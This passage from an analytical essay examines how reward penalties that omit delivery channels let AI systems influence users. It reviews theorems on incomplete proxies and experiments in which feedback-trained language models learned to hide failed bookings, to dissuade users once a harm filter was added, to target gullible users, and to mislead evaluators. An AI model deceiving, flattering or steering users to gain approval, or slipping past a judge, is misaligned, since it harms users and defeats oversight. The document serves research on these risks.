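Pan and colleagues tested a reward whose scope was too narrow. Their agent drove some of the cars where a slip road joins a highway, and its reward counted speeds only near the junction. True reward fell abruptly as the agent's neural network grew. Another of their cases is even closer to a missing penalty term. An agent setting social-distancing rules had a reward that included health and the economy but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it incurred a political cost.

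Only five of the nine flawed rewards lowered true reward, so a flawed objective doesn't always cause harm. That proportion means little for assistants, because Pan and colleagues built the nine cases by hand and only one was a scope flaw. Their finding about fine control is more relevant. When they let the traffic agent adjust its acceleration in smaller steps, its score on the flawed reward stayed about the same while true reward fell. An assistant that writes its own sentences has much finer control over its effect on a reader than a recommender that chooses among six mixtures of content.

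It remains unclear how serious the harm would be. A system engages in reward hacking when it scores well by exploiting a flawed objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most recorded cases were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes will produce a catastrophe, but limiting its capability to the right degree yields good results. In the four-option example, a system too weak to discover that pressing summaries raise its score would never send one, and the content penalty would work as intended.

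### What the model learns from past data

Real logs are unlikely to contain only neutral summaries. A model that can't see delivery will predict, for each article, the average shift over the deliveries that the operator happened to use with it. If editors sent a share $p_B$ of balanced articles and a share $p_O$ of one-sided articles pressingly, the predictions in the example become

$$P(\text{balanced}) = 6p_B \qquad P(\text{one-sided}) = 4 + 3p_O$$

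Suppose the editors sent 90% of one-sided articles pressingly and 10% of balanced ones. The model then predicts a shift of 6.7 for one-sided articles and 0.6 for balanced ones, a gap of 6.1. The true gap is 4 when the editors send both kinds neutrally and 1 when they send both pressingly. The predicted gap is due largely to delivery, but the model treats it as an effect of content.

Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*. In its simplest form, the true shift is $ax + bc$ plus noise, where x = 1 marks one-sided content and c = 1 marks pressing delivery. A regression of the shift on content alone estimates not a but

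$$a + b\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the shares of one-sided and balanced articles that went out pressingly. The bias disappears if delivery has no effect (b = 0) or if the editors used the same mix of deliveries for both kinds of article (δ = 0).

Such a bias can distort the choice of content in either direction. With the predictions of 6.7 and 0.6, the system stops sending the one-sided article at an even smaller penalty, once λ passes about 0.16, and still sends the balanced one with an urgent summary. Suppose instead that the editors used urgent summaries to liven up balanced articles, so that 90% of balanced articles had them and only 10% of one-sided articles did. The model would then predict 5.4 for balanced articles and 4.3 for one-sided ones. The system would send the one-sided article at every value of λ, so a penalty meant to protect readers would discourage balanced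 reporting.

Choosing delivery by coin toss while collecting the data would remove the bias but not the loophole. The predictions would be 3 for the balanced article and 5.5 for the one-sided one, a gap of 2.5, which is the average of 4 and 1. At λ = 1, the system would still send the pressing version of the balanced article. The penalty for that article would now be 3, but it would be the same for the neutral version, so pressing would still add nothing to the penalty.

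Ordinary accuracy tests would miss all of this. Records held back from the same period have the same mix of deliveries, so the model's predictions for them are right on average. The predictions go wrong when the system changes the mix. In the first case, the model predicts a shift of 0.6 from the balanced article, but the true shift is 6 once the system delivers every copy pressingly.

A mathematical result from August 2026 shows that such tests can guarantee little. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a designer who checks that a system's values rarely differ from human values by more than some tolerance, over states drawn from a fixed distribution. For continuous states, they prove that however strict the check is, some set of values passes it but rates highest the state that people consider worst. Their construction adds a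 narrow spike in value at that state. They acknowledge that such a spike is not a natural result of training, and the theorem gives no probability that training will produce one. An omitted channel needs no artificial spike, because the model's errors lie in the combinations of article and delivery that the operator rarely used, and the reward can draw the system towards them.

### When later choices reveal the shift

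A penalty can also use what people do afterwards. The 2022 method infers preferences from past choices, so if pressing summaries turn a user against the new homes and the user starts opening every story about protests, its estimate will change.

This doesn't help a designer previewing a policy before release, because a content-only simulator produces the same later picks after pressing summaries as after neutral ones.

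During training on live users, though, the designer can recompute the penalty as new picks arrive. Suppose they reveal a fraction φ of the shift that pressing delivery causes, soon enough to count against the system's score. The pressing balanced summary now costs 6φλ, and the system prefers the neutral one when

$$5 > 7 - 6\varphi\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varphi\lambda > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

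At λ = 1, the penalty works if the picks reveal just over a third of the shift. If they reveal only a tenth, a λ above about 3.3 is enough. A large enough λ therefore works unless the picks reveal none of the shift (φ = 0). Reinforcement learning can reduce a behaviour that precedes low scores even if the preference model attributes those scores to the wrong cause. But a large λ also suppresses changes that the user would welcome.

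In practice φ could be close to zero, because the shift may appear only after the period over which training adds up the score, or only off the platform. The shift may also take the form of reliance, which the model has no variable for.

Retraining the model on the new picks brings back the attribution problem, because the article is the only cause the model can represent. If the system had been sending every balanced article pressingly, the retrained model would predict a shift of 6 from balanced articles and 4 from one-sided ones. If the designer uses these forecasts as the new penalty, the system returns at every λ to the neutral one-sided summary it sent before there was a penalty.

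### How far a neglected variable moves

Computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general danger well before anyone proposed these penalties. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them.

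Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which people want more of, and each attribute i has a lowest possible value $b_i$. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states s are possible. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so all of them draw on the same limited resources. The system maximises a proxy, a stand-in for what people want, that is continuous and strictly increasing but mentions only J of the L attributes. Their Theorem 1 states that if the process of optimisation converges to a state s*, then every unmentioned attribute k ends at its minimum:

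$$s_k^* = b_k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum at s*, the system could lower it slightly and use the shared resources this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. Then s* could not have been the proxy's best state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four attributes count equally towards total utility, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls as optimisation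 continues.

The theorem only partly fits an assistant's delivery. Suppose the attributes are engagement, freedom from influence through content, and freedom from influence through delivery. The penalised objective includes the first two and increases in both, as the theorem requires. The shared constraint is more doubtful, because it requires that more pressure always allow more engagement. Pressing raises the reward from 5 to 7 for the balanced article, but lowers it from 8 to 7.5 for the one-sided article. Real users may mute an assistant that nags them, and in the walking trial behind HeartSteps, suggestions had less effect on people who had recently received many. Engagement may therefore peak at a moderate level of pressure, beyond which more pressure would reduce the system's reward.

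Convergence is also uncertain, because the delivery that earns the most reward may keep changing as users get used to a tone and operators retrain their assistants. The theorem's proof also assumes that attributes can be traded off in small amounts, which careful wording allows but an on-off choice does not. The algebra at the start of this section needs none of these assumptions, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the system sets an omitted channel at whatever level earns the most reward. That level is an extreme only if reward keeps rising all the way to that extreme.

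Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't establish that people end up worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Two valued features, x and y, can't fall below zero and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True value is x + y, but the system maximises x alone, and it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This leaves someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, worse off, but someone who began at (2, 2), with a total of 4, slightly better off, because the minimum of zero limited the loss in y.

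Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a stronger theorem, which gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The theorem requires that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and that states of the world too far in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. Neth objects that these conditions rule out reasonable utility functions, including any with a limit on how bad things can get. This objection matters for preference change. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, for example, preferences are vectors of length one, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and a harm measured by that distance has a maximum.

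One might hope to avoid extremes by giving the system a modest target instead of something to maximise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers this reply to Russell. A system told to produce 15 widgets has less reason to take drastic measures than one told to produce as many as it can. But the usual way to write such a target is to penalise the squared distance from 15, and the expected penalty splits into two parts:

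$$\mathbb{E}[(v-15)^2] = \operatorname{var}(v) + (\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2$$

The system can bring the second part to zero by doing its job, but it still gains by making the outcome unusually certain. An assistant with a target of five openings a week would score better with a user who opens exactly five every week than with one who averages five but varies. It could improve its score by making the user's habits more regular, and if the penalty had no variable for habit, doing so would not increase the penalty.

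A more direct solution in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. If the operator allowed only neutral summaries in the four-option example, a content penalty with λ above 3/4 would correctly select the balanced article. But the operator has to know about a channel to hold it constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. Path-specific objectives aim to remove the incentive, rather than the ability, to use a channel. The paper's other solution is to revise the proxy at regular intervals, but in its model the person revising the proxy can see the full state of the world, whereas the operator of an assistant can't see its users' preferences.

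Adding the missing variable may not be enough either. Cross and colleagues extend the attributes model to proxies that include every attribute and increase in all of them, but trade them off at different rates from people. They show that when the set of possible states is bounded, such a proxy can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst point on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example of a restaurant agent, the number of meals and customer satisfaction both matter, but some proxies that increase in both are highest where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. As with the spike, the theorem shows that these proxies exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

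Suppose the news designer adds delivery to the model but estimates the shift from the pressing balanced summary at 1 instead of 6. At λ = 1, that summary scores 6 and the neutral one scores 5, so the system still chooses the pressing one. It stops doing so once λ exceeds 2. Raising λ can therefore correct for an underestimated channel but not for an omitted one, though the designer must first find out that λ is too low.

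### An economic model that includes the channel

Economists have modeled a similar kind of influence with the channel included. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues describe a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time. Each product is of high or low quality, and some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or hidden costs keeps the user from noticing their faults. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and the user then discovers the low quality at a rate γ. Until that discovery, the user's opinion of the product improves, and the platform can raise the price to match.

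The paper compares two situations. In one, neither the platform nor the user can see which products are glossy. In the other, the platform has learned from similar customers which products start out glossy, and the user doesn't realise the platform knows. Only low-quality products can be glossy, so the platform can use this information either to steer the user away from bad products or to sell the user those products.

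Which of these is more profitable depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the user keeps buying a glossy product, the average time until discovery is 1/ρ + 1/γ. If discovery takes a week on average once the gloss has gone, a product whose gloss lasts two days on average goes undiscovered for about nine days, and one whose gloss lasts a year for about a year and a week. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss is sufficiently short-lived, the platform's extra information benefits both the user and the platform, because bad products soon stop selling and the platform earns more by avoiding them. When gloss is sufficiently long-lived, the extra information still raises the platform's profits but leaves the user worse off. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reports the same contrast.

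Both versions also show that a larger range of products can make long-lived gloss more harmful, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from. The 2023 proof assumes that there are already enough products and that the user initially has little idea which are good. Adding ways to word a message has a related effect under a content-only penalty. It can raise the reward from an article's highest-reward delivery but never lower it, while the penalty for the article stays the same.

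Gloss changes what people believe about a product, not what they want, so the model doesn't directly describe preference change. It also depends on users not understanding the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could treat any offer other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, which would make the platform's information useless to it.

Duration matters here too, and it affects the incentive as well as the harm. Training on long-run reward already discourages pressure that works for two days and then annoys people, because the assistant loses later chances to influence them. But it rewards pressure that works for months, which also changes the user for that long.

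The four-option example compared shifts at a single moment, and its conclusion could reverse once we count how long they last. Suppose the shift of 6 from the pressing balanced summary halves every day, while the shift of 4 from the neutral one-sided summary shrinks by only 5% a day. Added up over all later days, the shifts total 12 for the pressing one and 80 for the one-sided summary, so the penalty has helped. If the two rates are swapped, the totals are 120 and 8, and the penalty has done harm.

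## Training experiments in which systems find unpenalised influence

The algebra describes a system's incentive but doesn't show that training will produce a system that acts on it. A direct test would train an assistant with a penalty based on a preference-dynamics model that covers only content, then look for changes in the assistant's wording and timing. In the closest experiments, researchers trained a system for approval, blocked or monitored one kind of behaviour, and recorded what else changed.

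*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the language model playing them rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. They used the updated model for the next round and stopped when the ratings levelled off.

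| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim success, question the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
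| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours increased within a few rounds. Agreement with users' politics started high and rose further. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

### The booking task

A user asks the assistant to book something, such as three theatre tickets, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error, so the assistant can report it or hide it. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when they were told about the error, and training soon produced a model that told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes the model cast doubt on the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

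Williams and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and filter out of the training data any in which it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. GPT-4o-mini could see the failed tool call. Its instructions explained that the user could not, and gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

With the filter in place, the model no longer learned to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking.

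This resembles the four-option example, where penalising the one-sided article led the system to switch to a pressing summary of the balanced one. The filter removed the reward for lying, but admitting the error still earned poor ratings. Talking the user out of the trip earned good ratings and often got past the judge. This tactic is also closer to preference change, because a user who hears a false confirmation still wants to go to New York, while one who accepts the doubts about the weather may not.

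The judge, however, was not a preference-dynamics model, because it did not forecast what users would want. It received the whole text, including the remarks about the weather, but did not classify many of those remarks as harmful. This is closer to a badly estimated variable than a missing one, so a better judge might have detected the nudging. For the system in training, the behaviour goes unpenalised in either case.

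The users were also simulated, so the experiment showed that nudging earned good ratings from a language model, not that it changed any traveller's wishes. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values. The tool failed every time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. The error message also told the assistant not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have encouraged the nudging.

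### Where filtering helped, and where longer horizons added nothing

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour. It detected harm best when the harm was obvious, as in therapy talk and political questions, where the conversations that passed the judge were much less problematic than the model's average output. Even there, the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. In booking assistance and action advice, problematic conversations were still common after filtering.

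The researchers tried four versions of the filter: a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. No version was consistently best, and combining them didn't reliably add their benefits together. Mixing in standard safety data helped little in therapy talk, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

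The theory suggests that longer horizons should increase the reward from influence, as they did in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. Their results cover influence that is rewarded within a reply or two and leave slower kinds, such as reliance, untested.

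### Targeting a small minority

Most people seeking help with a gambling habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, and the others rated it poorly. Notes about each user, like those an assistant's memory might hold, described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

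When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. In another run, with equal numbers of both groups, the notes didn't use the word "gullible" and differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others blue, yet the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

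Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. If the model treats 2% of users badly and the rest well, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Standard tests did little better. Williams and colleagues used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. They also used a test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not remove the harm in therapy conversations.

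The behaviour extended beyond the exact situations in training, since a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests missed it because they contained too little that resembled the conversations in which training rewarded it.

### Misleading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, which used real people to measure the effect. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's judgements of a language model's outputs, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model.

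One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the first task, Wen and colleagues tried a reward model built for it and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests of each program, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

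Thirty-five people had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
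| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. After training, the model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators didn't make less effort, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs.

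Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. In the story task, training had cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given none of the story. Training therefore could not teach the model to find the right answer or reward it for doing so, and the model could only learn to make its argument sound good.

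Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They did find that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had been cut short.

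In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that popular training software often truncates text and that people with limited time cannot check a long article either. Both points are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward depends on how an argument sounds and not on whether it is right, but it is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF, with adequate information, has the same effect. Wen and colleagues also measured mistaken beliefs about answers and programs, not changes in what people wanted.

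### Steering people by the schedule alone

In the language-model experiments, the systems could change both what they told people and how they said it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave a learning system far less freedom. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using records of 484 people who had played it normally. They then trained a second system to steer these simulated players and tested it on 157 new people. The first network had much the same role as a preference-dynamics model, but the researchers used it to find influence rather than to penalise it.

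Players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the system decided whether each square would earn a reward if chosen. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could favour its target square only through their timing. Players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from an equal division of rewards.

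In simulations, the system rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. It began with a run of rewards on the target, then spaced them out once the player was choosing it consistently. When the player switched to the other square, the system briefly rewarded the target more often.

A model that recorded only the number of rewards assigned to each square would treat this schedule and an even-handed one as identical, so a penalty based on that model would be the same for both. But although the same number of rewards was available on each square, players collected more from the target square and missed many on the other.

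A second experiment separates order from content more clearly. Over 350 trials, players had to press a key when they saw one kind of shape but not when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of trials. The system could change only the order, and every player saw the same number of each shape. It received no information about how individual players were doing. The system spread the rare shapes across the task but placed more of them near the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

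Dezfouli and colleagues also tested a ten-round investment game in which the system decided how much of a player's money to return. A version trained for profit repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. This game doesn't isolate timing, because the system could vary the amounts as well as their order.

The steering was less effective on people than on the network trained to imitate them, which chose the target square 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a system may push people into situations absent from the original data, where the network's predictions are poor. The behaviour studied was also simple, since players chose squares and pressed keys for small payments. Nobody measured whether players still favoured the target square afterwards.

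Other researchers have used the same reward-scheduling task on a larger scale. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which 3,521 people each made 100 choices against one of several algorithms, again with 25 rewards on each side. One algorithm, RaCaS, rewarded players for staying with the target side in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards. The pattern stopped if the player tried the other side.

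### Newer experiments with language models

Meta has since applied training on real users' reactions to its commercial assistant, Meta AI, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

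| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts were in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues took care that the reward model did not favour long or short replies, and average length changed by only 1–2%. The objective included terms for helpfulness and safety, but none for cheerfulness or goodbyes.

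This is the best evidence so far that training on real approval can change delivery, but it does not demonstrate substitution. No comparison run used a reward model that favoured length, so the experiment can't show whether controlling length pushed the change into tone. The protected qualities also declined, with the helpfulness score falling by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the strongest. Hearts measure approval, so the test doesn't show whether cheerful replies changed what anyone wanted.

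Training for hearts also complicates the usual worry about engagement, because it taught the model a habit that could shorten use of the product. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes for no reason, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the training did not penalise them for disobeying. Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, the rate of false claims in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for Alibaba's Qwen model, but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for Llama.

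Some of these changes altered the facts, such as a raised death toll in a news post. Others were closer to framing, such as changing a candidate from a "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of the radical left's assault on it. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so training on a simulated audience carried over to human choices in that case. The link between success and harm is weaker than the headline count suggests. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, but its win rate against the untrained version improved by at most about half a percentage point.

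A system that changes its tone may also change its content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief. A content model might therefore detect part of a change in tone through the errors that come with it.

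Such habits can also arise before a system is trained on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers had published the whole training process. It found that most of the sycophancy arose before preference training, when the models learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. That fits the high level of political agreement in the Llama model before Williams and colleagues began rewarding it. A manipulation penalty applied only in the final stage of training would not discourage a flattering tone the system already had, unless the penalty included a variable for tone.

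## Experiments on wording, timing and emotional appeals

Training for approval can change how a system delivers its messages, but a penalty that ignores delivery misses an influence only if delivery changes what people want. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a message. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the message. The ideal experiment would give everyone the same information, vary only its wording, timing or tone, and ask people some weeks later what they want. Existing experiments fall short because many also change some of the information and most end within the hour.

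Several experiments report their results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random person from the treated group scores higher than one from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

### The same facts in different words

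Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people how to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives, offering a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying.

A model that recorded only the outcomes would predict the same choices for both groups, although their choices differed by 50 percentage points. But each person made one hypothetical choice, and the experiment did not test whether anyone came to value lives differently.

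In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide how to change American defence spending while talking to a chatbot. Some used a neutral chatbot, and others used one of two that framed the issue around particular values. The researchers controlled the content so that framing would be the main difference. People who talked to the value-framed chatbots changed their budget choices significantly compared with the neutral group. A budget choice is closer to a preference than an answer to the disease problem is, because it expresses what someone wants a government to do, but the experiment covered only one decision on one policy.

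When the frame clashed with their own values, some people held more firmly to the budget they had preferred at the start. A model that predicts only average shifts could miss this effect. If a headline moves half its readers two points towards the new homes and the other half two points away, the average shift is zero, and so is a penalty based on it, although every reader has moved. To predict these opposing shifts, the model would need both the wording and the reader's values as inputs.

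### Suggestions inside the user's own sentences

An autocomplete assistant can influence people in a way a news feed can't, because its users adopt its words as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw a suggested continuation in grey about 1.5 seconds after they paused, and could accept it word by word. GPT-3 wrote these suggestions under a hidden instruction to argue that social media is either good or bad.

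In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by about the same amount (d = 0.19). The effect on the essays was larger (about d = 0.5), but some of that came from people accepting suggestions to save time. People who spent four to six minutes writing still leaned towards the assistant's side (d = 0.34), so convenience doesn't explain the whole effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

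Participants took the survey minutes after writing the essay, so the shift in opinion may have faded by the next day. Few of them noticed the bias. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those whose views it supported and 30% of those whose views it opposed.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A designer who asked users to recall their earlier preferences could therefore get a baseline already shifted towards the assistant's position, and would underestimate the change.

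The experiment also leaves open whether the arguments or their delivery changed people's minds, since the control group saw no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect. They point out that essays leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should have built up gradually. This is weak evidence, because a suggestion could supply a new argument even in the first sentence.

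Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about public issues with a biased autocomplete assistant, and a survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards its position. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions presented as static text to read. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, likewise concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect.

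This comparison comes closer than the other writing experiments to isolating the effect of delivery, since the suggestions were available in both forms. Some of the difference could still come from attention, because someone who has to accept or reject each phrase may read it more carefully than someone who skims a block of text. But a model that takes only the suggestions' content as input would not capture that effect either.

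Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it afterwards. Neither warning measurably reduced the shift in attitudes, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such suggestions work by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, then elaborated on what it had proposed. They felt in full control because they could edit anything. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

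An operator who logs only accepted suggestions would therefore miss part of the influence. The log would have to include everything the assistant displayed, even text the user rejected or ignored.

Autocomplete also makes it hard to separate wording from content. For example, if an assistant suggests the word "however", it adds no facts about social media, but the writer may go on to supply an objection from memory.

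### Summaries that change what a review conveys

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models change the tone of what they summarise. They used another language model to label each original text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average across the models, the two labels differed in 26.4% of cases.

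Alessa and colleagues then tested the effect on buyers by having 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, the researchers add that people would also pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary. The published abstract describes buyers as 32% more likely to purchase, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 62% over the original rate.

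This is a large effect, but the researchers had selected summaries that turned a neutral or negative review positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four older models made this change in only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers.

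The purchase result is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two percentages differ by more than chance, and reported a value of 78. That value is impossible with only 70 yes-or-no answers, so people must have made several decisions each, but a standard chi-squared test treats each decision as if it came from a different person.

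More importantly, the experiment did not hold content constant. A summary that turns a complaint into a recommendation gives the buyer different information, and Alessa and colleagues describe these summaries as incorrect.

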